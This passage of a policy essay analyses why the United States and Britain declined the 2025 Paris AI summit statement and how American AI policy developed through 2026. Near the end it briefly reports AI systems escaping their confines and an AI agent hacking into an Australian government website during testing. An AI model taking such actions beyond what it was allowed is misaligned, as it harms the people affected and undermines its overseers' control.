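Transformer predicted a refusal when it published the leaked draft in the week before the summit. Bradley thought that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interest, and that if it refused, Britain should consider declining too. Both countries declined. Bradley based his predictions on the draft, and Transformer doesn't mention him having any inside knowledge of the American position.

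On 8 February, people involved in the summit told Reuters that a text was still being negotiated and that getting both the United States and China to sign it would be a big achievement. They would not say whether there were disagreements. The European Union had already approved its version, so the organisers presumably hoped the Americans would accept something close to it.

### Britain's different complaint

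Britain also refused to sign, but explained why. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address the "harder questions around national security". Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so sustainability cannot have been its objection.

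Not everyone believed the British government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI and society, said it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", although the official objection was that it was too vague. According to the Times, Downing Street appeared to have sided with Washington. Matt Warman, a former minister who led a trade association for AI companies, thought Britain was right to try to attract American investment but also saw a need for international cooperation.

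Downing Street insisted that the decision was "not about the US" and concerned Britain's own interests. In the same week, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that Britain would go ahead with mandatory safety testing that would affect American companies and would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington. This gives Downing Street's account some support, since a government simply following Trump would not have made those announcements. Perhaps Britain had a real complaint about the text and also found it convenient not to leave the United States alone.

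Britain and the United States both refused to sign, but they wanted different changes. Britain wanted more about security and clearer language on global governance. The United States, as far as anyone can tell, wanted less about governance, inclusion and the environment. France could have met the American objections by deleting passages and the British objection on security by adding some, which would have left a short text on security. But the clearer language on global governance that Britain also wanted would have made the text worse for the United States.

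### Why the refusal proves little about safety

Several news organisations wrongly called the statement an AI safety declaration in their headlines, including Semafor in *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) and Tech.co in *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Semafor's first sentence, however, correctly describes a call for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. A reader who saw only the headlines would conclude that the Trump administration had rejected an agreement on AI safety.

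No such agreement was available to sign. Some safety advocates urged governments not to sign the Paris statement, while MacCarthy wanted the United States to sign because doing so would help push speculative AI risks aside. People on opposite sides of the safety debate therefore agreed that the statement did little for safety.

The refusal is probably weak evidence about American attitudes to safety, because even an administration open to a safety agreement was unlikely to sign the Paris statement. It could want joint work on biological weapons and still reject a text about inclusion, sustainability and the United Nations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an administration would have refused the statement 90 per cent of the time, and one hostile to all safety cooperation 95 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after the refusal, raise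 the probability of the hostile one only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

A government's other actions around the refusal are more informative. When Britain declined to sign, its spokesman added that security remained "a vital part of AI's future" and that the government would continue to support its AI safety institute. The Trump administration could have done the same without giving anything up, by rejecting the vocabulary and praising the institute network that it chaired. It did nearly the opposite with its delegation.

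### Who went to Paris

Vance led the American group. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent its principal deputy director, Lynne Parker, and its senior adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan. People close to the planning told Reuters that the administration had cancelled trips by officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including representatives of the US AI Safety Institute (*Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff*, 2025). The institute and the departments did not immediately comment.

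The administration kept the institute's staff at home, although there was work for them in Paris, such as the British and OECD meeting on risk thresholds. The wording on inclusion doesn't explain that decision, which suggests that the administration gave the work a low priority even before Vance spoke.

There are more innocent explanations for the decision. The administration was less than three weeks old and had cancelled travel for officials from two large departments, so it may not have had the institute in particular in mind. It may also have seen little use for testers at a summit about investment. The decision suggests indifference to the institute's diplomacy, but it is far from proof that the United States meant to end it.

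### What Vance objected to

The speech is better evidence than the refusal because Vance talked about safety directly. He made four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025): American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States would be the partner of choice for others; excessive regulation could kill the industry; AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and the administration would make sure that American workers gained from the technology.

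Vance told the delegates at the start that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Later he said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He welcomed the "deregulatory flavor" of many of the conference's discussions, so he seems to have liked the summit better than its closing statement.

Vance's most developed argument against safety rules was that dominant companies may seek them for their own benefit. He said that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already dominate the market, and that when such a company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. The French AI commission had raised the same suspicion a year earlier.

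This argument weakens one part of the case for a safety summit. Supporters of the cover argument think the Americans would have been embarrassed to reject a principle that OpenAI, Google and Meta had accepted in Seoul. But Vance saw the support of large companies as a reason for distrust. Although he did not name these three in the passage, his description fits them.

Vance's complaints about European law were more specific. He criticised the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, for making American companies take down content, and the General Data Protection Regulation, its privacy law, for burdening small firms with legal costs. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. These complaints had little to do with the Paris statement, which would have placed no new obligations on companies. Tasioulas and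 colleagues pointed out that the statement left countries room to regulate in different ways.

Vance was harsher on China, though he did not name it. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and warned that countries that worked with them would be "chaining" themselves to a master. He showed the same hostility at the official dinner on 10 February. According to Worldcrunch, he left just before the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, spoke. The Times instead reports that he walked out in protest at China's comments.

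A text about severe AI risks would have met some of these objections and escaped others.

| Vance's objection | Did it apply to the Paris statement? | Would it have applied to a safety text? |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about safety distracts from opportunity | Barely | Yes, directly |
| Dominant companies want safety rules for their own benefit | Only slightly, through the reference to voluntary commitments | Yes, above all if governments had built on the companies' promises |
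| Precautionary regulation would cripple the industry | Little, since there were no rules | Yes for shared limits, much less for shared testing |
| Rules on misinformation are censorship | Yes, through the promise on information integrity | No, if it kept to severe harms |
| European laws burden American companies | No | No |
| Allies are driving out reliable energy | Possibly, through the passages on sustainability | No |
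| Countries should not partner with authoritarian regimes | Yes, since China was to sign | Yes, if China took part |

A safety text would have avoided the objections about speech, energy and European law. Those objections took up much of the speech, but only the one about energy is close to an objection reported from the negotiations, which concerned the environment. A safety text would, however, have conflicted with his views on safety, dominant companies and precaution. A safety summit modelled on Bletchley would also have included China.

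Vance did leave some room for international cooperation on AI risk. Near the end, he said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", only that "focus matters". He wanted "international regulatory regimes" that encourage AI instead of strangling it, which suggests that he did not oppose every international arrangement. He also promised to work with allies to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". In closing, he compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones.

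That is a different theory of AI risk from the one at Bletchley. The danger comes from whoever holds the weapon, and the remedy is to keep it from enemies. Of the two examples that ministers had given in Seoul, this theory covers AI that helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons fairly well, but it leaves out systems that escape their owners' control.

Vance's speech may not show how he would have spoken at a safety-focused summit. He was at a summit about opportunity, on his first foreign trip as vice president, and he did not mention testing, thresholds or biological weapons because he had no need to. At a conference on those subjects he would have had to be more specific, and he might have been more careful. But he was suspicious of safety rules in general, and of the companies that support them, and he gave no hint that this depended on the French programme.

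Vance's speech makes it very unlikely that the United States would have signed any text with shared limits on frontier models, particularly if China had helped to write it. It would have been more likely to sign an agreement among allies to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and hostile states, since Vance came close to proposing one himself.

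## Was American policy already settled?

The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in the Trump administration's fourth week. Anyone arguing that American policy had already shifted therefore needs evidence from before February 2025. There is plenty of evidence on domestic AI rules, but the administration's first documents contain almost nothing about international work. The administration also made most of the important decisions about its own testing institute months after the summit.

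### The campaign promise

Within about two months of Biden signing his AI order, Trump had promised to cancel it. He told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would do so "on Day One", and would also ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Bletchley summit had ended the month before. France had agreed to host a later summit, but Macron did not ask Bouverot to organise it until March 2024, so Trump cannot have been reacting to her agenda.

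The Republican Party then made the promise part of its new platform, which the Republican National Committee's executive committee approved on 8 July 2024 and convention delegates adopted on 15 July (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). In the AI passage, quoted by Fortune (2024), Republicans promised to repeal a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Fortune added that AI was not yet a top concern for American voters, so Trump probably faced little public pressure to make the promise or drop it.

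Four days after the convention vote, Bouverot told an American podcast audience why she disliked the word "safety". Republicans and the French organisers had each decided to move away from the 2023 approach, and there is no sign that either influenced the other. This timing is the best evidence for the prior-shift argument.

The promise was narrow, however. Republicans objected to Biden's order because they thought it restricted speech and slowed companies. They did not mention the Bletchley declaration, tests for biological or cyber dangers, or work with other governments. A foreign diplomat reading the platform in the summer of 2024 could have been fairly confident that Biden's order would end, but would have had to guess whether the United States would keep testing models with Britain and Singapore.

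### The January orders

Trump kept his promise on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when he revoked the AI order along with a batch of Biden's other measures in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He opened that document with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. He later confirmed the AI order's revocation in a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He evidently cancelled the AI order as part of a general removal of his predecessor's policies, without waiting for a review of the dangers of AI.

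Three days later he signed the replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register. Trump declared it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He gave his officials three tasks:

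- Within 180 days, his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security had to submit an action plan for achieving that policy.
- The same advisers had to start at once on a review of everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, or propose to do so.
- Within 60 days, the White House budget office had to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

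The order contains nothing about summits, the institute network, risk thresholds or agreements with other countries. Its 180-day period ran until 22 July 2025. Vance spoke in Paris on the nineteenth day, so the administration still had more than five months to decide its AI policy. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that the order was "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* also emphasised how short the order was and how much it left to the reviews.

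The omission is weak evidence of Trump's position on international AI work. A president uses an executive order to instruct American agencies, and would not normally announce in one what his diplomats will sign abroad. The order would have the same gap whether Trump had no view on international AI work or had already decided to have nothing to do with it.

Two parts of the order did relate to that work indirectly. One was the aim of "dominance". A government with that aim can still compare tests with its allies, because the country with the best models loses little by doing so. A shared limit on what companies may build is harder to accept, because it would restrict the leading country's companies first. The ministers in Seoul had wanted to develop proposals for thresholds, but from 23 January 2025 written US policy was difficult to reconcile with such thresholds.

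The other was the review. The US AI Safety Institute had been launched to carry out Biden's order (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*), so its activities were exactly what Trump's advisers had to examine. Gastfriend said that agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked the order. He did not say whether the freeze extended to the institute's work with foreign governments. If it did, American experts would have had little new to offer in Paris, even at a summit devoted to thresholds.

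### The institute loses its director

On 5 February 2025, five days before the summit, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced that she would leave. During her year as director, the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release and worked with similar bodies abroad, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). Kelly said she was confident that the institute's future was "bright", but Reuters reported that the administration's plans for it were unclear.

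Kelly's departure alone is weak evidence of a change in policy. She had worked in Biden's White House and helped write the order that Trump revoked, so a new president of the other party would probably have replaced her anyway. But she left just as the United States, which chaired the institute network, was keeping its own institute's technical staff out of its Paris delegation, as BusinessWorld's *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff* also reported.

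On 19 February, eight days after the refusal, Axios and Bloomberg reported on planned staff cuts at NIST, the institute's parent agency. The next day, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the revocation of Biden's order had not abolished the institute, but that it now seemed "effectively done for anyway".

Trump promised to undo Biden's policy and did so, but his administration did not close the institute responsible for international testing that spring. If it had, there would be little doubt that American policy was already settled. Anyone who infers from the events of January and February that everything was already decided has to explain why the institute survived.

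### A new name and a narrower task

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, he complained that national security had long been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He promised that innovators would no longer face such limits, but also that CAISI would ensure commercial AI systems were secure.

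The centre stayed inside NIST. It became the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, as NIST (2025) told an advisory committee that month. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign influence through American adversaries' AI systems.

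Lutnick's list overlaps considerably with the concerns raised at Bletchley and Seoul about cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It omits the other danger that ministers described in Seoul, a system that escapes human oversight, and the word "demonstrable" may have been meant to exclude that danger. The list is close to the view Vance had presented in Paris, of AI as a weapon to keep out of the wrong hands.

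Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In a statement by MacKenzie (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, thought the new name marked a deeper shift in the government's priorities, away from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

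MacKenzie's group was right about the testing, at least for a time. CAISI kept publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed until 2026. Carvao's worry about public accountability has looked better founded since the reports stopped.

Importantly for international cooperation, the United States still had a body that could take part, although its purpose had become more national. Under Biden, the Commerce Department had presented the institute as the centre of a global network. NIST's short summary of the change mentions industry and other parts of the Commerce Department but not foreign partners. The summary is a few lines written for an advisory committee, not a statement of foreign policy, but it gives a fair idea of what the department wanted to emphasise.

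The institute network survived too, and was later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the American institute, it dropped "safety" from its name. The new name describes the technical work its members began in November 2024. A government that distrusts talk of AI safety could still want reliable measurements. But the name doesn't show how much the United States contributed after January 2025, and a country can remain a member while doing very little.

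### The plan of July 2025

The administration published its plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on 23 July 2025, one day after the deadline in Trump's order. It lists more than 90 federal actions under three headings, the third of which covers diplomacy and security. The plan was the full strategy Gastfriend had been waiting for, and the first good evidence of what the administration wanted from other countries.

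The *AI Action Plan*'s aims include keeping the US government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models" and investing in biosecurity. Nobody could have predicted these aims from the 2024 platform or from Vance's remark about "hand-wringing". Testing the most capable models for severe dangers was official policy five months after Meyer had all but written off the government's testing institute.

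On international bodies, the plan is much closer to what the campaign and the Paris refusal had suggested. Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", federal agencies were to use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for Washington's preferred approach to AI governance, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The administration therefore meant to stay in at least some of these bodies, but as a competitor trying to stop China from shaping the rules.

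The plan also includes an "enduring global alliance" built on American technology. Allies would buy American AI, help enforce export controls on advanced chips, and align their own protections with American ones. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* approved of the aim of countering China in governance bodies, but found that the plan treated partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles "to be brought into compliance". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) made the same criticism in its title. It warned that countries worried about their sovereignty could turn to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run without a contract with an American company.

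Such an alliance would leave more decisions to the United States than the AI risk cooperation of 2023 and 2024 did. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments were trying to reach a common understanding of the dangers, and each kept the right to make its own policy. Under the plan, the United States would assess the dangers itself and then ask its allies to adopt its controls. An ally might get useful protection, but it would have little say over which risks mattered or how much risk was acceptable.

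It is hard to tell whether the administration had already decided on this in January. The hostility to global rules is consistent with what Trump and his officials had done since taking office, including withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. But Reuters reported on 8 February that it was unclear whether the United States would reach a consensus with other countries in Paris, and that members of Congress were pressing Trump to consider tighter controls on chips for China. The general direction was probably fixed by then, but how the administration would pursue it and what role testing would have were still undecided.

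### Intervention at home in 2026

In 2026 the administration became directly involved in the release of frontier models. In June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit new models for government review. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the order "slimmed-down" and part of a wider effort to loosen federal oversight, because the review was voluntary and the alternative had been mandatory testing. By contrast, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the administration had created a licensing requirement in practice, although the order explicitly ruled one out. According to Lawfare, the government could have access to top models up to 30 days before their release.

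Lawfare's main evidence was that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The models did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

Stanciuc's description is closer to the text, since a company could decline the review without breaking any rule. But after the Commerce Department had taken two leading models off the market for more than two weeks, a company would have to be brave to decline, so Lawfare's description is closer to how the system worked.

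Sixteen months after Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, the Trump administration made an American company withdraw its best products. No international agreement before Paris had gone that far. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decided for itself whether a model was too dangerous to deploy, and the ministers' thresholds remained only a plan. The administration was evidently willing to restrict frontier AI when it held the power itself.

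Export controls are national law, and Washington can impose or lift them without consulting anyone. They are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they fit the administration's view of AI as an American advantage that others might steal or misuse. Their use against Anthropic shows serious concern about what powerful models could do in the wrong hands, but it does not suggest that the administration wanted other governments involved in such decisions.

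### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of the large technology companies met Trump at the White House and signed a safety accord. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) linked the accord to mounting public and political pressure after reports of AI systems escaping their confines. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing.

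In 2025 the administration had concentrated on people who might misuse AI, and Lutnick's list had left out systems that slip out of their makers' control. By the autumn of 2026, such systems had become a political problem that Trump could not ignore. The Seoul ministers had described almost the same danger two years earlier, when it was easier to dismiss as speculation.

Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they complied. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness, because they were also promises by large companies to control themselves, and nobody was responsible for checking them. So the administration had no objection in principle to voluntary safety promises, even from the dominant companies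 whose motives Vance had questioned, and it was prepared to arrange them itself in Washington with no other government involved.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order was separate from the accord. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House celebrated the order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". Changing the term did nothing for safety.

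On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. It had four members and was led by Jay Clayton, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Trump said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and protect Americans' interests, ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported. He also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. The administration had begun to treat those risks as a matter for the president, but it still put American leadership first.

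### The testing centre in November 2026

The government's own testers benefited little from this attention. The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST then became acting director alongside his main job. After the change of vocabulary, the centre was also renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

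The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, even though most of the leading developers are American. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre is supposed to examine, was urging policymakers to give it more money and support.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because the president has more reason to control what the centre publishes if it matters more to him.

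The secrecy is also a problem for other countries. Foreign institutes can learn from American tests only if the Americans share the results, and those results stopped appearing publicly in 2026. Officials may still have exchanged findings in private, but The Information reported in early November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that the administration would not disclose details of its arrangements for reviewing models. Governments that wanted to build common methods with the United States would have struggled to find out which methods it used.

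The condition of the centre is the best reason to doubt that the administration was deeply concerned about risk. A seriously worried government would presumably hire more testers and keep a director for longer than three months. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models does suggest real concern, because it was costly to an American company and had nothing to do with public relations abroad. Most likely, the administration reacted strongly to particular models and incidents but had little interest in building an institution. Such concern can lead to a drastic decision within a week but is a poor basis for joint research that takes years.

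### Concern about risk and dislike of global rules

Since 2025, the American government has taken AI risk more seriously without becoming much more willing to cooperate on it, although people often assume the two go together. Between the Paris summit and the autumn of 2026, the administration went from mocking safety worries to restricting model releases and asking companies for safety promises. Its attitude to global rules hardly changed. In February 2026 it used the New Delhi summit to announce "the rejection of global governance" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

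The two attitudes can vary separately because they have different sources. American concern about risk rose as models became more capable, incidents mounted and the public grew more alarmed. The dislike of multilateral agreements came from a general view of sovereignty, which Trump applied to health, climate and human rights as well as to AI. An escaped AI agent gives a president a reason to act, but not a reason to act through the United Nations. It could even make him less willing to share control, if he thinks whoever controls the most powerful systems will have a decisive advantage.

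Supporters of the prior-shift argument can show that Trump had committed himself against Biden's domestic AI policy more than a year before the summit, and that he was acting on a wider distrust of international commitments from his first day in office, but not that he had decided by February 2025 to give up work on severe risks. At that point the AI Safety Institute still existed and the AI Action Plan had not been written, and the administration later made testing frontier models a national priority.

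DFRLab's account of a worldwide turn towards competition also needs qualifying. It reported that Macron promised at the Paris summit that Europe would "simplify" its rules and said "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world". The account fairly described the mood in February 2025, but Washington's mood on safety changed after little more than a year.

A summit might have preserved three kinds of cooperation: shared limits, technical work and declarations. Shared limits were the least compatible with American policy in January 2025, because Trump had just made dominance the official aim. Technical work was the most open, because he had ordered a review of it and nobody yet knew the result. He had no written policy against signing a declaration, but his administration would have resisted one that gave global institutions a larger role, however worried its officials were about AI.

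For the same reason, a later American refusal to sign a safety document does not prove indifference to the danger. The United States attended the November 2026 meeting on the Paris Call and did not sign, but Trump had hosted his own safety accord only six weeks earlier.

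## Did France's agenda make the American exit easier?

When Vance arrived in Paris, his government had made up its mind about global rules but not about severe AI risks, so France's choices could still have mattered. The argument that France gave the Americans cover contains five separate claims. France may have reduced the political consequences of refusing to sign, supplied an excuse for it, made Vance's opinions sound normal, divided the allies who might have objected, or removed a promise that the Americans would otherwise have had to break in public. Any of these should have left some evidence, such as officials using the excuse, allies trying and failing to apply pressure, or the Americans offering to sign a different text.

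### What the critics blamed France for

Most of the summit's critics complained that it neglected the major risks of AI, which is a narrower complaint than that it lost the United States. Yoshua Bengio wrote that world leaders had to take these risks "much more seriously" and that the summit had missed the opportunity, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. Stuart Russell told Transformer that the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

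Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thanked the French government in his statement but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks and on economic disruption. He asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He was blunter on the Hard Fork podcast, predicting that some people at the conference were "going to look like fools" (quoted in Reece, 2025).

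None of the three claimed that France had driven the Americans away. Russell spoke before the refusal, and Amodei did not mention it. In a RUSI commentary, Campos and Touzet called the summit a setback for managing AI risk, but they did not connect that to the American decision. In another, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the French had "excised" discussions of risk, but he attributed the collapse of consensus mainly to a political realignment that he had underestimated.

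Shakeel Hashim, writing about the summit in Transformer, came closer to the stronger claim. He called the final statement "both substanceless and divisive" and blamed France for not helping the United States and China reach agreements. "Divisive" suggests that the text itself helped divide governments. But Hashim also called Vance's speech jingoistic, so he can hardly have thought the Americans had come to Paris hoping to cooperate.

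Peter Wildeford and Max Tegmark both blamed the refusals to sign on the statement itself. Wildeford wrote that it focused on the wrong issues and so "fractured the international community", leading the United States and Britain not to sign. Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called the declaration weak and said that "this weakness led countries not to sign" (quoted in Davies, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). Tegmark had an interest in this explanation, because it made each refusal count as support for his own complaint.

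Tegmark's account fits Britain, which said the text did too little on national security. It fits the United States badly, since most of the reported American objections were to things the statement included. Wildeford's version is more plausible because the Trump administration could have disliked the "wrong issues" themselves. Neither offered evidence about American motives or said that the administration would have signed a text that was stronger on safety.

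Zvi Mowshowitz was as angry with France as anyone, but he put much of the blame on Washington. In his account, the American delegation demanded the removal of serious safety language and then refused to sign anyway because of "DEI-flavored talk" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The evidence does not fully support his claim about the safety language. Biological weapons and loss of control were already missing from the draft of 30 January, when the administration was ten days old. The Americans reportedly wanted existential risk, the environment and the United Nations left out, and only the first of these concerned safety. Torchio also criticised the summit's record on safety but attributed the breakdown to "Trumpian politics". So even among the people with most reason to blame France, few thought it had caused the American exit.

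### The campaign against signing

Some safety advocates wanted governments to reject the declaration. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign because it considered the text extremely vague and unambitious. After the leak, the researcher Daniel Eth wrote that if the text really avoided weapons of mass destruction and loss of control in favour of "DEI stuff", the United States should not sign it. Herbie Bradley had made a similar recommendation about the draft in comments to Transformer.

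When both countries refused to sign, Eth said he was proud of them, and Mowshowitz, who quotes him, agreed that they were right to refuse. The policy commentator Connor Axiotes was unsure how happy to be, because neither government seemed to have refused in order to take a stand for AI safety.

His unease is justified. Advocates can consistently praise the refusal and still blame France for writing a text so poor that any government would have rejected it, whether or not it worried about AI risk. But they cannot also treat the missing signature itself as a loss to safety. If France did any harm here, it was by sparing the Americans the harder choice of whether to reject a better text.

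### A refusal that cost nothing on safety

The simplest version of the cover argument is that refusing a text on biological weapons would have exposed the administration to criticism that refusing the Paris statement did not. If so, the people most worried about AI risk should have been unusually gentle about the refusal, and they were. Wildeford and Eth welcomed it. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact did object, but to the British refusal. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said that decision risked the country's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI (Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a reprint from the Guardian). The harshest attacks on the Americans were about Vance's speech.

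A government with some interest in safety should also have shown it, for example by complaining that the statement was weak on security or by signing something narrower. Britain did both. Nobody who reported on the negotiations mentioned an American proposal for a security text, and the changes the Americans reportedly wanted were deletions.

The low political risk of refusing to sign the summit declaration matters only if a higher risk would have changed the American decision. In its first weeks, the administration also sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court and dismantled the American aid agency, as Worldcrunch pointed out. Both steps drew far more criticism than refusing to sign an AI declaration would have. Because France had made the summit about opportunity, Vance could have ignored safety altogether, as a politician worried about looking careless would have done. Instead,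 he invited criticism by making a point of dismissing safety in his opening remarks.

France therefore did make refusal cheaper, but there is no sign that the administration was looking at the price.

### An excuse in the word "inclusive"

The second claim is that France gave the Americans a reason unrelated to AI risk for refusing to sign the declaration. That reason would have been useful at home, where Trump was campaigning against diversity programmes, so one would expect the White House to have boasted about rejecting a "woke" declaration, or at least to have explained its refusal in those terms.

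The US objection to the agreement's wording reached the public only through unnamed sources. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* recounts that journalists were asking British ministers about it by Monday 10 February. Many observers believed the reports. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ó hÉigeartaigh mocked France for being "so diligent with its red pen for every mention of risk" while leaving in phrases that sounded like diversity politics.

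Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that the United States had also reportedly tried to keep existential risk, the environment and the United Nations out of the text, which makes it less likely that the Americans just wanted an excuse not to sign. A delegation looking only for a pretext would have had good reason to leave those passages alone. The attempt suggests that at least some American officials were still considering signing. If so, France may have lost the signature by refusing to edit its text, which would be a more serious charge than supplying an excuse.

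Removing the passages that the Americans disliked might have won their signature and spared France an embarrassing headline, but it would have preserved very little American cooperation on AI risk. The statement would still have contained nothing about weapons, dangerous capabilities or testing, so the administration could have signed it and still acted exactly as it did.

A safety-focused summit might not have avoided the problem either. At Seoul, ministers promised to work on risk thresholds in a text with "Inclusivity" in its title, and the Biden administration signed it without difficulty. Diplomats use such words out of habit, to bring in as many countries as possible. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, told Davies that "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing without a shared understanding of them. A French text that followed Seoul closely could easily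 have included the same words, and anyone who wanted to object to them could have.

### A host who was also selling opportunity

The French programme probably had its clearest effect on the atmosphere in which Vance spoke. If it made his position look ordinary, one would expect other leaders to have said similar things and his audience to have reacted mildly.

There is good evidence that France's agenda made the American exit easier. Axios reported a "consistent message" at the Grand Palais that the opportunities of AI now far outweighed the threats. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said the biggest risk might be missing out. OpenAI executives said that in private meetings, government leaders cared more about getting large data centres built in their countries than about safety. Macron promoted French nuclear electricity with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", adapted from Trump's slogan "drill,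 baby, drill". Before the summit, an official at the French presidency had told Reuters that AI was "a vector of competitiveness for France and for Europe".

The European Union was retreating from some of its own plans, too. It withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that even liability rules had become too much. According to CSIS, Ursula von der Leyen, who spoke directly after Vance, also talked about action and optimism, although he did not stay to listen. Vance's speech would have seemed much more out of place at Bletchley. In Paris, according to Axios, neither the speech nor the two refusals did much to dampen the enthusiasm.

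Vance's audience nevertheless noticed a break. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that the speech was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration, in the article copied by Unique Tokens. Macron answered Vance the same day. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, the BBC reported, and he warned that AI would divide the world if people lost trust in it. Von der Leyen told the summit that AI "has to be safe". Macron and Vance agreed that safety had received too much attention but disagreed about regulation, the main subject of Vance's speech.

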